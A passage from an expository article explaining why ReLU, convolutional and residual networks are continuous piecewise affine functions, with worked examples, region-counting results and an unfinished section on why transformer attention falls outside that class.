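# Piecewise affine neural networks: which architectures qualify, and what continuity tells us about their behaviour far from the data

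## What a piecewise affine function is, and why a fully connected ReLU network is one

The input to a neural network is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, so every possible input is a point in d-dimensional space. A piecewise affine network divides this space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region its output is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. The best-known networks of this kind use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero.

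This geometry makes a large network easier to reason about, because even a trained network with millions of weights can be described near almost any input by one matrix and one vector. Researchers count the regions to measure how complicated a function a network of a given size can compute, and they use the shape of the regions to prove how a classifier behaves on inputs far from its training data. Most of these proofs rely on the regions being convex and finite in number, on the pieces meeting without jumps, or on both. These two properties are easy to confuse because a ReLU network always has both.

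### Affine functions, regions and two loose words

An affine function has the form x ↦ Vx + a, where V is a matrix and a is a vector. With one input and one output, its graph is a straight line with slope V and height a at zero. Strictly speaking, an affine function is linear only if a = 0, in which case its graph passes through the origin and doubling the input doubles the output.

Most of the literature uses "linear" for both linear and affine functions. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, note that the functions they define as continuous piecewise linear are really piecewise affine, and that they keep the old name for consistency with other work. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, say that they use the two words interchangeably. This does little harm as long as the reader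 remembers that a function called "linear" may include a constant term.

The regions are closed polyhedra, meaning intersections of finitely many half-spaces. A half-space is the set of points satisfying an inequality of the form w·x + b ≥ 0, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, including the boundary. In the plane, triangles, strips, wedges and half-planes are all closed polyhedra, and so is the whole plane, which takes no inequalities. Every polyhedron is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it, because half-spaces are convex and intersecting them preserves convexity.

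A function on d-dimensional space is continuous piecewise affine (CPWA; many papers write CPWL) if finitely many closed polyhedra cover the space and the function is affine on each of them. These polyhedra are called its linear regions. If the function has several outputs, intersecting the regions of the separate outputs gives one set of regions that works for all of them.

The word "polytope" is also used loosely. In geometry it means a bounded polyhedron, and Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, and Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2023), in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, use it that way. Many other papers also apply it to unbounded regions. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*,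 call all linear regions polytopes and note that the outer ones extend to infinity. *SyReNN* (2021) uses the word for bounded sets unless it specifies otherwise, and defines piecewise linear functions using "possibly-unbounded polytopes". The looser usage continues in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), which describes a ReLU network as partitioning its input space into finitely many convex polytopes.

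That last description is not literally correct. Finitely many bounded sets cannot cover an unbounded space, so every piecewise affine function on the whole of d-dimensional space has at least one unbounded region, which is not a polytope in the strict sense. On a bounded domain, such as the box of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, each region is a true polytope. Questions about distant inputs concern the unbounded regions, so in that setting "polytope" should be read as "polyhedron, possibly unbounded".

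### Why closed regions rule out jumps

The definition of a CPWA function does not require continuity, despite the name, because continuity follows from the affine regions being closed and covering the space. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) notes this in passing, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a short proof.

Take any point x. Some of the regions contain x and the others do not. A closed region that does not contain x lies at some positive distance from it, and because there are only finitely many regions, one of these distances is the smallest. Now take a point y closer to x than that smallest distance. It must lie in some region, since the regions cover the space, and that region must also contain x. On it the function is a single affine map, with matrix V say, so

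f(y) − f(x) = V(y − x).

As y approaches x, the right-hand side goes to zero no matter which of the regions around x contains y, so f is continuous at x.

This proof requires finitely many closed regions, but they need not be convex or have flat sides. If the regions are not closed, or there are infinitely many of them, the function can have jumps.

If the pieces need not be closed, the function can jump. The step function, which is 0 for t < 0 and 1 for t ≥ 0, is constant, hence affine, on each of two convex pieces that cover the line. The left piece is not closed because it lacks its boundary point, t = 0. If we added that point, the function would have to equal 0 there to stay affine on the piece, but it equals 1. Whenever a function made of finitely many affine pieces has a jump, at least one piece is missing part of its boundary.

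The number of pieces must also be finite. The closed intervals from −∞ to −1, from −1 to −1/2, from −1/2 to −1/3 and so on cover the negative numbers, and adding the closed half-line from 0 upwards covers the whole line. The step function is constant on each of these closed sets, yet it jumps at zero. The intervals get arbitrarily close to zero without containing it, so there is no smallest distance between zero and an interval, and the proof fails at that step.

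A definition that describes the pieces in some other way must include continuity as a separate condition. Petersen and Zech require the function to be continuous and to equal one of finitely many affine functions at every point. The step function meets the second condition, with the constants 0 and 1 as its affine functions, and is excluded only because it isn't continuous. Goujon and colleagues require both continuity and closed pieces, which is redundant but harmless.

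### From layers to one matrix and one vector

A fully connected network computes its output in layers. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before it, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU to the result. Suppose there are m hidden layers, and collect the weights of layer k in a matrix Wₖ and its biases in a vector bₖ. Starting from g₀(x) = x, the network computes for k = 1, …, m

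fₖ(x) = Wₖ gₖ₋₁(x) + bₖ,

gₖ(x) = max(0, fₖ(x)), entry by entry.

The numbers in fₖ(x) are the pre-activations of layer k. The output layer has no ReLU, so the network returns fₘ₊₁(x) = Wₘ₊₁ gₘ(x) + bₘ₊₁.

In a classifier, the entries of this output are the logits, one raw score for each class. Softmax turns them into probabilities by assigning class i the value exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over all classes. The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, and with two classes the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−|z₁ − z₂|)). The logits are a piecewise affine function of the input, but the probabilities are generally not, because the exponential is not affine on any interval. Statements about confidence follow from applying softmax to the logits.

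To see why, follow Hein and colleagues and fix one input x. For that input, the ReLU does nothing more than multiply each pre-activation by 1 or by 0. Let Dₖ(x) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer k whose pre-activation is positive and a 0 for every other unit. (Hein and colleagues write Σ for this matrix; D is the letter of Stargalla and colleagues.) Then gₖ(x) = Dₖ(x) fₖ(x), and with one hidden layer the output is

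f₂(x) = W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂D₁W₁x + (W₂D₁b₁ + b₂).

Repeating the substitution for further layers gives fₖ(x) = Vₖx + aₖ with

Vₖ = Wₖ Dₖ₋₁ Wₖ₋₁ Dₖ₋₂ ⋯ D₁ W₁,

aₖ = bₖ + Wₖ Dₖ₋₁ bₖ₋₁ + Wₖ Dₖ₋₁ Wₖ₋₁ Dₖ₋₂ bₖ₋₂ + … + Wₖ Dₖ₋₁ ⋯ W₂ D₁ b₁.

So V is the product of the weight matrices after D sets the rows of the inactive units to zero. The vector a is a sum of biases, each multiplied by the masked matrices of the layers after it.

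This alone does not prove that the network is piecewise affine, because the matrices D depend on x. We still need to find the set of inputs on which they stay the same.

In the first hidden layer this is easy. The pre-activation of each unit is an affine function of the input over the whole space, so requiring the unit to stay on, or to stay off, confines the input to a half-space. Intersect these half-spaces, one for each unit of the layer. On the intersection D₁ is constant, and therefore the pre-activations of the second layer are affine functions there, with the V₂ and a₂ of the formula above. Each second-layer unit now contributes a half-space of its own, and so on up to the last hidden layer. If the network has N hidden units in total, the region around x consists of all points z that satisfy N inequalities,

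sᵢ (vᵢ·z + aᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N,

where vᵢ and aᵢ are the row and the entry that belong to unit i in the product formula, and the sign sᵢ is +1 if the unit is active at x and −1 if it is not. The region is a closed polyhedron, and on all of it the network equals one affine function.

The inequalities include the boundary, where a pre-activation is exactly zero. Multiplying zero by 1 or by 0 gives the same result, so with the ReLU each region's affine formula remains correct on its edge. An activation that returns t + 1 for positive t and 0 otherwise would also give one half-space per hidden unit and finitely many convex regions. But at t = 0 its two formulas would give 1 and 0, so at least one neighbouring region would have to exclude the edge, and the network's output could jump there.

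Hein and colleagues' version can give the wrong region, but only at inputs where some pre-activation is exactly zero. They define the region by the signs of the pre-activations at x, and a sign of 0 imposes no condition. For the single unit max(0, t) at t = 0, the region is therefore the entire line, on which max(0, t) is not affine. Giving the sign −1 to every unit that D counts as inactive, including those at exactly zero, fixes the problem.

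With that convention, every input lies in the region of its own pattern of active and inactive units. N units have at most 2ᴺ patterns, so at most 2ᴺ closed polyhedra cover the space, as the definition requires. Some of these polyhedra may be thin, meaning that they lie inside a hyperplane. For instance, the network max(0, t) − max(0, −t) returns t. Its patterns are "first unit on" for positive t, "second unit on" for negative t, and "both off" at t = 0, and the region of this last pattern is a single point. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that we can always discard thin regions. Finitely many hyperplanes cannot fill even a small ball, so every point of a thin region also belongs to one of the full-dimensional regions that remain.

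A quicker proof, which does not produce the matrix formula, uses the fact that a composition of CPWA functions is CPWA. If the inner function h equals Mx + b on a region C, and the outer function is affine on a region D defined by linear inequalities in h, then substituting Mx + b into those inequalities gives linear inequalities in x. The points of C that h sends into D therefore form a closed polyhedron, on which the composed function is affine. The ReLU on a vector of n numbers is CPWA, and its regions are the 2ⁿ orthants, the sets on which the sign of every coordinate is fixed. A fully connected network is a chain of affine maps and ReLUs, so it is CPWA too. The same argument covers other CPWA layers, such as convolutions and max pooling. Conversely, every CPWA function is the output of some ReLU network.

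### Two hidden units, worked by hand

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two logits is small enough to write out completely. Let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

z₁ = h₁ + h₂ and z₂ = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1.

In matrix form, W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), with b₁ = (−1, 0), and W₂ has the rows (1, 1) and (2, −1), with b₂ = (0, 1).

If both hidden units are active, D₁ is the identity matrix, so V = W₂W₁, which has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The constant is a = W₂b₁ + b₂ = (−1, −2) + (0, 1) = (−1, −1). The logits are therefore z₁ = 2x₁ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ + 3x₂ − 1. For the other three cases, we replace the 1 in D₁ with a 0 for each inactive unit and multiply again.

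| Active units | Region | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2x₁ − 1 | x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 |
| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ + 1 |
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | 1 |

The lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ cross at right angles at (½, ½), and the four regions are the wedges between them. Both units are active in the right wedge, neither is active in the left, only h₁ is active in the upper, and only h₂ is active in the lower. All four wedges are unbounded, so none of them is a polytope in the strict sense.

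We can check the table at the input (2, 0), where h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2. The definition of the network gives z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. The input lies in the right-hand wedge, where the affine formulas also give 2·2 − 1 = 3 and 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. The logits differ by 2, so the classifier predicts the first class with confidence 1/(1 + exp(−2)), about 0.88. In the left-hand wedge, the logits are 0 and 1 at every point, so the classifier predicts the second class with a confidence of about 0.73.

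The wedge with both units active and the wedge with only h₂ active share the edge x₁ + x₂ = 1 with x₁ ≥ ½, and their formulas agree at every point on it. Substituting x₂ = 1 − x₁ into the formulas for the first wedge gives z₁ = 2x₁ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ + 3 − 3x₁ − 1 = 2 − 2x₁. The same substitution for the second wedge gives z₁ = x₁ − (1 − x₁) = 2x₁ − 1 and z₂ = −x₁ + (1 − x₁) + 1 = 2 − 2x₁. At the corner (½, ½), all four pairs of formulas give the logits 0 and 1.

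The formulas agree at the edge because they differ only by the contribution of h₁, which is zero there. Subtracting the formulas for h₂ alone from the formulas for both units leaves x₁ + x₂ − 1 in the first logit and 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) in the second. These differences are the pre-activation of h₁ multiplied by its weights into the two logits, 1 and 2. Crossing the edge switches h₁ on, which can change the slopes abruptly in directions that cross the edge, but both formulas have the same slope along it.

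### Deeper layers, and what counts as one region

With a single hidden layer, every boundary is a complete straight line, or a complete hyperplane in higher dimensions. With more layers the boundaries bend. Stargalla and colleagues work through a network that shows how, with two hidden layers of three units each and all biases zero. In the notation used above, its first layer computes max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂). The first unit of its second layer has the pre-activation

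−max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) = x₂ − max(0, x₁),

which is zero along the curve x₂ = max(0, x₁). This curve follows the horizontal axis from the left as far as the origin, and from there it climbs diagonally. Within any region of the first layer the unit still contributes one straight boundary, as the derivation requires. It contributes a different one on the two sides of the line x₁ = 0, because the first-layer unit max(0, x₁) switches on there.

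Stargalla and colleagues then pick the pattern in which the first two units of each layer are active. The six hidden units give six conditions, but four are redundant, since one is 0 ≤ 0 and three repeat or follow from the others. The remaining two, x₁ > 0 and x₂ > x₁, define a wedge on which the network's output is −x₁.

Over the whole plane this network computes max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)). Above the bent curve its output is 0 on the left and −x₁ on the right, and below the curve it is −x₂. The network has three linear regions if we count one for each affine function, but at least four if every region must be convex. This is because the area below the curve is not convex, since it contains the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2) but not their midpoint (0, 1). The hidden units have seven patterns, of which five fill an area and two occur only on half-lines.

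All of these counts are in use. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, and traced several small errors in published work to confusion between them. The definitions range from the patterns of the hidden units to the largest sets on which the function is affine, whether or not those sets are connected. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) defines a region as a maximal connected set on which the network is affine, which makes the whole area below the bent curve one region. If connectedness is not required, a region can consist of separate parts. Goujon and colleagues give the example max(0, min(x + 1, 1 − x)), a tent that is zero to the left of −1 and to the right of 1, so those two separate intervals belong to the same region. The two-unit network has four regions under every definition, because each of its four patterns fills a wedge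 and the four affine maps are distinct.

Some of the definitions describe the function, and others describe the weights that produce it. Suppose we add a third hidden unit max(0, x₁) to the two-unit network and give it weight zero in both logits. The function doesn't change, but the line x₁ = 0 cuts through the wedges, and the three hidden units now divide the plane into seven regions. For this reason, *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Function Spaces* (2026) distinguishes the subdivision determined by a network's parameters from the set of points where the function has a kink, which is the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

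Convex pieces are the useful ones for proofs about behaviour along straight lines, even though they are not unique and may be smaller than necessary. A line meets a convex set in one unbroken stretch, so an input that moves in a fixed direction and leaves a convex region never returns to it. The area below the bent curve is not convex, and an input moving from left to right along the line x₂ = ½x₁ + ½ starts inside it, leaves it at x₁ = −1 and enters it again at x₁ = 1.

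## A convolutional residual network, layer by layer

A ResNet-type image classifier has only one fully connected layer, at the end. Before that, the image passes through convolutions, batch normalisation, ReLUs, pooling and shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. Once training has ended, the logits are still a CPWA function of the pixels. A few rules for combining CPWA functions cover all of these layers, so we can prove this without a new matrix derivation for every design.

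### Rules for combining CPWA functions

Suppose f is affine on each of K regions and g is affine on each of L regions of the same input space. Intersecting each region of f with each region of g gives at most KL closed polyhedra that cover the space, and both functions are affine on each polyhedron. The sum f + g is therefore CPWA, and so is the stacked function (f, g), which lists the outputs of both. KL is often an overestimate. As Goujon and colleagues illustrate, two partitions with three convex regions each can produce nine regions in the plane but at most five on a line, where each partition has only two boundary points.

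Maxima and minima follow from the same intersections. Where f and g are both affine, the condition g − f ≥ 0 cuts the region along a flat boundary, and max(f, g) equals g on one side and f on the other. In terms of the ReLU,

max(f, g) = f + ReLU(g − f) and min(f, g) = f − ReLU(f − g).

Composition is the rule that allows depth. It follows, as in the previous section, from substituting the formula of the inner function h on a region C, Mx + b, into the inequalities that define a region of the outer function g. Written out, an inequality w·y + c ≥ 0 becomes

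(Mᵀw)·x + (w·b + c) ≥ 0,

which is again a half-space, unless Mᵀw = 0, in which case the condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Intersecting these half-spaces with C gives one region of the composition, so if h has K regions and g has L, there are at most KL. A network has finitely many layers, so the count stays finite.

The intersection with C is necessary for convexity. Without it, the preimage of a half-space under h can have a bent boundary, as in the two-hidden-layer example in the previous section.

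Products and quotients of CPWA functions are generally not CPWA. The function t is affine, but t·t is a parabola, and 1/(1 + |t|) is curved on both sides of zero. Multiplying by a constant preserves the property, so a layer can apply a trained weight matrix and remain CPWA. Attention and layer normalisation generally break the property because they multiply or divide by quantities that depend on the input. A few products of this kind are still CPWA, for example max(0, t)·max(0, −t), which is always zero.

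### Convolution and batch normalisation

A convolution slides a short list of weights, the kernel, along its input and takes a weighted sum at every position. With five input numbers and the kernel (p, q, r), there are three positions, and the layer multiplies the input by the matrix

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | q | r | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | p | q | r | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | p | q | r |

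For the kernel (−1, 0, 1) and the input (2, 2, 5, 5, 5), the output is (3, 3, 0), which is nonzero near the step from 2 to 5 and zero where the input is flat. The convolution has three free weights, repeated in every row of its weight matrix, whereas a fully connected layer of the same size would have fifteen.

Convolving an image is also multiplication by a matrix, once we write the pixels in one long list. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives the example of a 3 × 3 kernel on a 4 × 4 image. The matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns, and each row contains the nine kernel weights and seven zeros. The layer remains affine if we pad the image with zeros, skip positions or add a bias for each channel (one of the grids of numbers that a convolution outputs).

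Batch normalisation usually comes next. For each channel it subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

t ↦ γ(t − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. This formula contains a division, yet at test time it is harmless. As *Batch Normalization* (2015) explains, the mean and variance are then fixed numbers, so the layer multiplies t by γ/√(σ² + ε) and adds a constant. If μ = 3, σ² + ε = 4, γ = 2 and β = 1, for example, the whole layer is t ↦ t − 2. We can absorb this map into the convolution before it by rescaling the kernel and changing the bias.

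During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others. Take a batch of two whose values in some channel are t and s, and set γ = 1 and β = 0. The mean is (t + s)/2 and the variance is (t − s)²/4, which gives the first image the normalised value

(t − s)/√((t − s)² + 4ε).

This is a smooth S-shaped curve in t. With ε = 0, it would be a step from −1 to 1 at t = s. In training mode, the network is therefore not a CPWA function of the image, or even of the whole batch.

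*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) notes that the batch size, the source of the data and the algorithm for computing the statistics vary between applications. These choices can affect how well a model generalises, but they do not affect the CPWA property as long as the statistics are fixed before the test image arrives.

### Pooling

Pooling shrinks a grid of numbers by replacing each small block with a single value. Average pooling is linear. For a block of four entries, the corresponding row of its matrix has 1/4 in four places and zeros elsewhere. Max pooling keeps the largest entry. It is CPWA by the composition rule, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). For four entries, we can take the maximum of each of two pairs and then the maximum of the two results.

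In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) write max pooling as multiplication by a matrix that depends on the input. Each row has a single 1, at the position of the largest entry in its pooling block. The matrix stays the same as long as the largest entry in each block remains the largest, which takes three linear inequalities for a block of four. When two entries tie for largest, choosing either one gives the same result, so the output doesn't jump.

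Some definitions of max pooling include a ReLU. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) defines it as max(0, u₁, …, u_k), which adds a region where every uᵢ is negative and the output is zero.

### A residual block is not linear

A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) writes this as y = F(x) + x, and puts a matrix W_s on the shortcut if x and F(x) have different sizes. Without biases, a block with two layers has F(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x). Another ReLU follows the addition, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes. F is CPWA by the composition rule and x is affine, so their sum is CPWA.

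Papers often describe these layers less precisely. Hein and colleagues write of convolutional, residual and skip layers that "all these layers are just linear mappings". The addition in a residual block is linear in the pair (x, F(x)), but the block as a whole is not linear in x, because F contains a ReLU. The formulation of Croce and colleagues may explain the wording. They treat every ReLU as a separate layer and let each layer take the outputs of all earlier layers as input. A skip layer then only adds two lists of numbers, so it is affine. Hein and colleagues are still correct to conclude that the network is CPWA.

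We can see the difference in a block with two inputs and two hidden units. Let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 1),

F(x) = (−2h₁, h₁ − h₂).

The sum x + F(x) is then (x₁ − 2h₁, x₂ + h₁ − h₂), with a different formula for each pattern of active units:

| Active units | Region | x + F(x) |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ 1 | (−x₁ + 2x₂, x₁ − x₂ + 1) |
| h₁ only | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≤ 1 | (−x₁ + 2x₂, x₁) |
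| h₂ only | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≥ 1 | (x₁, 1) |
| neither | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≤ 1 | (x₁, x₂) |

At the input (3, 2), both hidden units equal 1, so F(x) = (−2, 0) and the sum x + F(x) is (1, 2), which matches the first row. At (5, 2), the hidden units are 3 and 1, so F(x) = (−6, 2) and the sum is (−1, 4). The ReLU after the addition leaves (1, 2) unchanged and turns (−1, 4) into (0, 4).

An affine function maps the midpoint of two inputs to the midpoint of their outputs. This block maps (1, 0) to (−1, 1) and (−1, 0) to (−1, 0), so if it were affine, it would map their midpoint, the origin, to (−1, ½). Instead, it maps the origin to (0, 0), so it is neither affine nor linear.

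Within each region, the block before its final ReLU has the matrix I + W₂D₁W₁, where I is the identity matrix and D₁ switches off the inactive units as before. In the region where both units are active, W₂W₁ has the rows (−2, 2) and (1, −2). Adding the identity gives (−1, 2) and (1, −1), the coefficients in the first row of the table. The final ReLU cuts this region along the line x₁ = 2x₂, where the first entry of the sum changes sign. Over the whole plane, the final ReLU raises the number of activation patterns that occupy a nonzero area from four to ten.

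Other networks concatenate layer outputs instead of adding them. In a DenseNet, each layer within a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block as one long list. This list is a CPWA function of the input by the stacking rule, and the next convolution acts on it.

Ordinary layers can also implement both kinds of shortcut. Huchette and colleagues point out that extra units can pass a value t through the layers that the shortcut skips. If t is never negative, one ReLU unit with weight 1 is enough. Otherwise, two units can carry it as max(0, t) − max(0, −t). A residual network is therefore a fully connected ReLU network with many weights fixed at 0 or 1, though storing it in that form is inefficient.

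### The whole classifier

The remaining layer to check is dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. At test time it either does nothing or multiplies every unit by the same constant, depending on the implementation, and both operations are linear. Some users leave dropout on at test time and average over several random draws. Each fixed draw gives a CPWA network, so the average of the logits over finitely many draws is also CPWA, but the average of the softmax probabilities generally is not.

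A typical classifier first passes the image through a convolution, batch normalisation, a ReLU and max pooling. A series of residual blocks follows. Average pooling then reduces each channel to one number, and a fully connected layer turns these numbers into logits. Every step is affine or CPWA, so the whole network is CPWA by the composition rule.

Croce and colleagues show that only the ReLUs and max pooling contribute to the inequalities that define the region around an image. Each ReLU unit adds one, and each pool of p entries adds p − 1. Convolutions, batch normalisation at test time, average pooling and additions use the same formula everywhere, so they affect the inequalities from later layers but add none. Croce and colleagues count a unit at exactly zero as active, which avoids the gap in the definition that Hein and colleagues use.

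Croce and colleagues needed this description for an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the predicted class. Their largest network had more than 2.8 million units. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, so the matrices that express all those units in terms of the input would have about 8.6 billion entries. They never store these matrices. Their algorithm needs only the product of each matrix with a given vector, which the network can compute layer by layer, so the one-matrix description is usable even for large networks.

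### Other activations and graph networks

The closure rules still apply if any other CPWA activation replaces the ReLU, including all of the following. Huchette and colleagues give most of the definitions.

| Activation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | t for t > 0, and εt otherwise, with a small fixed ε |
| Parametric ReLU | t for t > 0, and at otherwise, with a learned a |
| Hard tanh | max(−1, min(1, t)) |
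| Hard sigmoid | max(0, min(1, t + ½)) |
| ReLU6 | min(6, max(0, t)) |
| Maxout | the largest of several affine functions of the previous layer |

The parametric ReLU's learned slope is fixed after training, like any other weight, so the activation is still piecewise affine. Hard tanh and ReLU6 have three pieces instead of two, so each unit adds up to two parallel boundaries within each region of the earlier layers. A maxout unit with k affine functions divides its input space into at most k convex regions.

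An activation may also act on several numbers at once. GroupSort divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. As long as the ranking of a group's inputs by size does not change, sorting is a fixed permutation, which is a linear map. Goujon and colleagues count one region for each possible ranking, so a group of three has six regions.

Huchette and colleagues also list the linear threshold unit, which is the step function from the previous section except that it outputs 0 when its input is 0. It is discontinuous, so the closure rules for CPWA functions do not apply to it.

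Graph networks fit the same pattern if the graph is fixed. Such a network stores a list of numbers at each node, and each layer combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours before applying weights and an activation. If three nodes in a row have the values a, b and c, summing over neighbours gives b, a + c and b, which is a linear map. Taking the maximum gives b, max(a, c) and b, which is CPWA. The mean is also linear, because each node's number of neighbours is fixed.

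The graph must be fixed because the output can be discontinuous if the graph depends on the input. For example, if the network connects each node to its nearest neighbours, computed from the input values, a small change in the input can replace one neighbour with another and make the output jump.

### Listing the regions with AffineLens

The closure rules guarantee that a trained network has a finite number of regions, but they don't give the number. In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) present a method that lists the regions exactly within a bounded set of inputs. They write that earlier work mostly either proved bounds on the number of regions, including for graph networks, or sampled inputs and risked missing small regions. Their method handles fully connected and convolutional layers, pooling, residual connections and batch normalisation with frozen statistics.

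The search starts from a box of inputs and goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. Each first-layer unit has a hyperplane on which its pre-activation is zero. A linear program, meaning an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, checks which hyperplanes cross the box. The remaining units stay on or off throughout.
2. AffineLens builds the region around a starting point and records the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it.
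3. It crosses each side of that region into the neighbouring one, using linear programs to check that the neighbour is not empty, and continues until it finds no new regions.
4. Inside every region it has found, the units of the next layer are affine functions of the input, so it repeats the search there with their hyperplanes.

The search finds every region because the parent region is convex. A straight segment between any two regions with the same parent stays inside that parent, and after a slight shift of one endpoint, it crosses the hyperplanes one at a time, moving from each region to a neighbour.

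Wei and colleagues define an affine region as a maximal connected set on which the network is affine, but their procedure separates regions by activation pattern and does not merge neighbours that have the same affine function. Their counts are best read as the number of activation patterns that occur on a set of inputs with nonzero volume.

Most of the networks they tested were small, because the number of linear programs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In networks with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained for 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data), they found 742 regions for two inputs and 2,149,855 for five. The standard formula for hyperplane arrangements gives a maximum of 2,081 regions for 64 hyperplanes in two dimensions and 8,303,633 in five. The trained networks reached about 36% and 26% of these limits inside the box.

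Adding layers also increased the number of regions, though unevenly. With three inputs and 16 units per layer, networks with two, three and four layers had 1,077, 3,505 and 10,524 regions. With 32 units per layer, they had 12,442, 96,551 and 102,922, so the fourth layer added only about 7%. In a separate test with five layers, widening an early layer produced more regions during the first 50 epochs than widening a late one.

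Wei and colleagues tested residual connections by training networks of width 32 with and without them, keeping everything else the same, on a two-dimensional dataset of two interlocking crescents.

| Residual connections | Regions after 100 epochs, with / without | Regions after 5,000 epochs, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,317 / 1,701 | 5,449 / 3,518 |
| 3 | 3,776 / 2,491 | 9,439 / 4,786 |
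| 4 | 5,658 / 3,796 | 21,263 / 7,026 |

The networks with residual connections had more regions in every comparison, and about three times as many in the largest one. But the table gives only one count for each setting, so it doesn't show how much the result varies between random initialisations.

Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, make that missing comparison using a different exact algorithm. For each of six small architectures, they initialised 50 networks with skip connections and 50 without, and counted regions before any training. The average was significantly higher with skip connections in all six cases, so the effect does not depend on training. The difference ranged from 52.3 versus 42.4 regions, for three layers of four units, to 206.8 versus 117.7, for six layers of five. Joyce and Verschelde suggest that adding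 an earlier layer's output tilts the new boundaries so that they cut more of the existing regions, but leave the proof to future work.

The evidence from AffineLens on convolutional networks is visual. Wei and colleagues trained a small AlexNet-style network on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and a LeNet-style network on MNIST (handwritten digits), then picked two input dimensions at random and drew the region boundaries in that plane. The boundaries formed more regular patterns, often resembling a grid, than those of fully connected networks trained on the same data. Wei and colleagues present these pictures as qualitative, and a plane through a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions shows very little of the full partition.

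Joyce and Verschelde instead measured how often a test image shares a region with a training image. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units for five epochs. On MNIST, an average of 3,201 of the 10,000 test images fell in a region that also contained a training image, or 2,140 if the network had a skip connection. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the averages were 7.3 and 4.1 out of 10,000, so nearly every test image lay in a region with none of the 50,000 training images. These networks classified only 39% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so they are far from practical models.

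## A transformer block and other designs outside the class

Once trained, a residual image classifier multiplies one function of its input by another only in max pooling and the ReLU, which are still piecewise affine. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, multiplies and divides such functions in every block.

A language model first replaces each token of a text (a word or part of a word) with a vector of numbers. A transformer block takes a sequence X of these vectors, x₁, …, x_N, and returns a sequence of the same length, and the model stacks many blocks. We can then ask whether the final output is a CPWA function of all the numbers in X. In a common arrangement, each block computes

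Y = X + Attention(Norm(X)),

Z = Y + FeedForward(Norm(Y)).

The residual connections and trained weight matrices in a transformer block preserve the continuous piecewise affine (CPWA) property. The original 2017 transformer used ReLUs in its feed-forward layers, so only its attention and normalisation were outside the class. Many later language models replaced the ReLU with activation functions that are also outside the class.

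One test rules out most of these components. Along any straight line, a CPWA function has only finitely many slopes. If a function's slope along a line changes continuously from one value to another, it takes infinitely many values, so the function is not CPWA.

### Softmax attention

Attention multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices, which gives a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values,

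zᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ, with pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d_k) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d_k),

where d_k is the number of entries in a key. The weights pᵢⱼ are therefore the softmax of the scores qᵢ·kⱼ/√d_k. A model runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs linearly.

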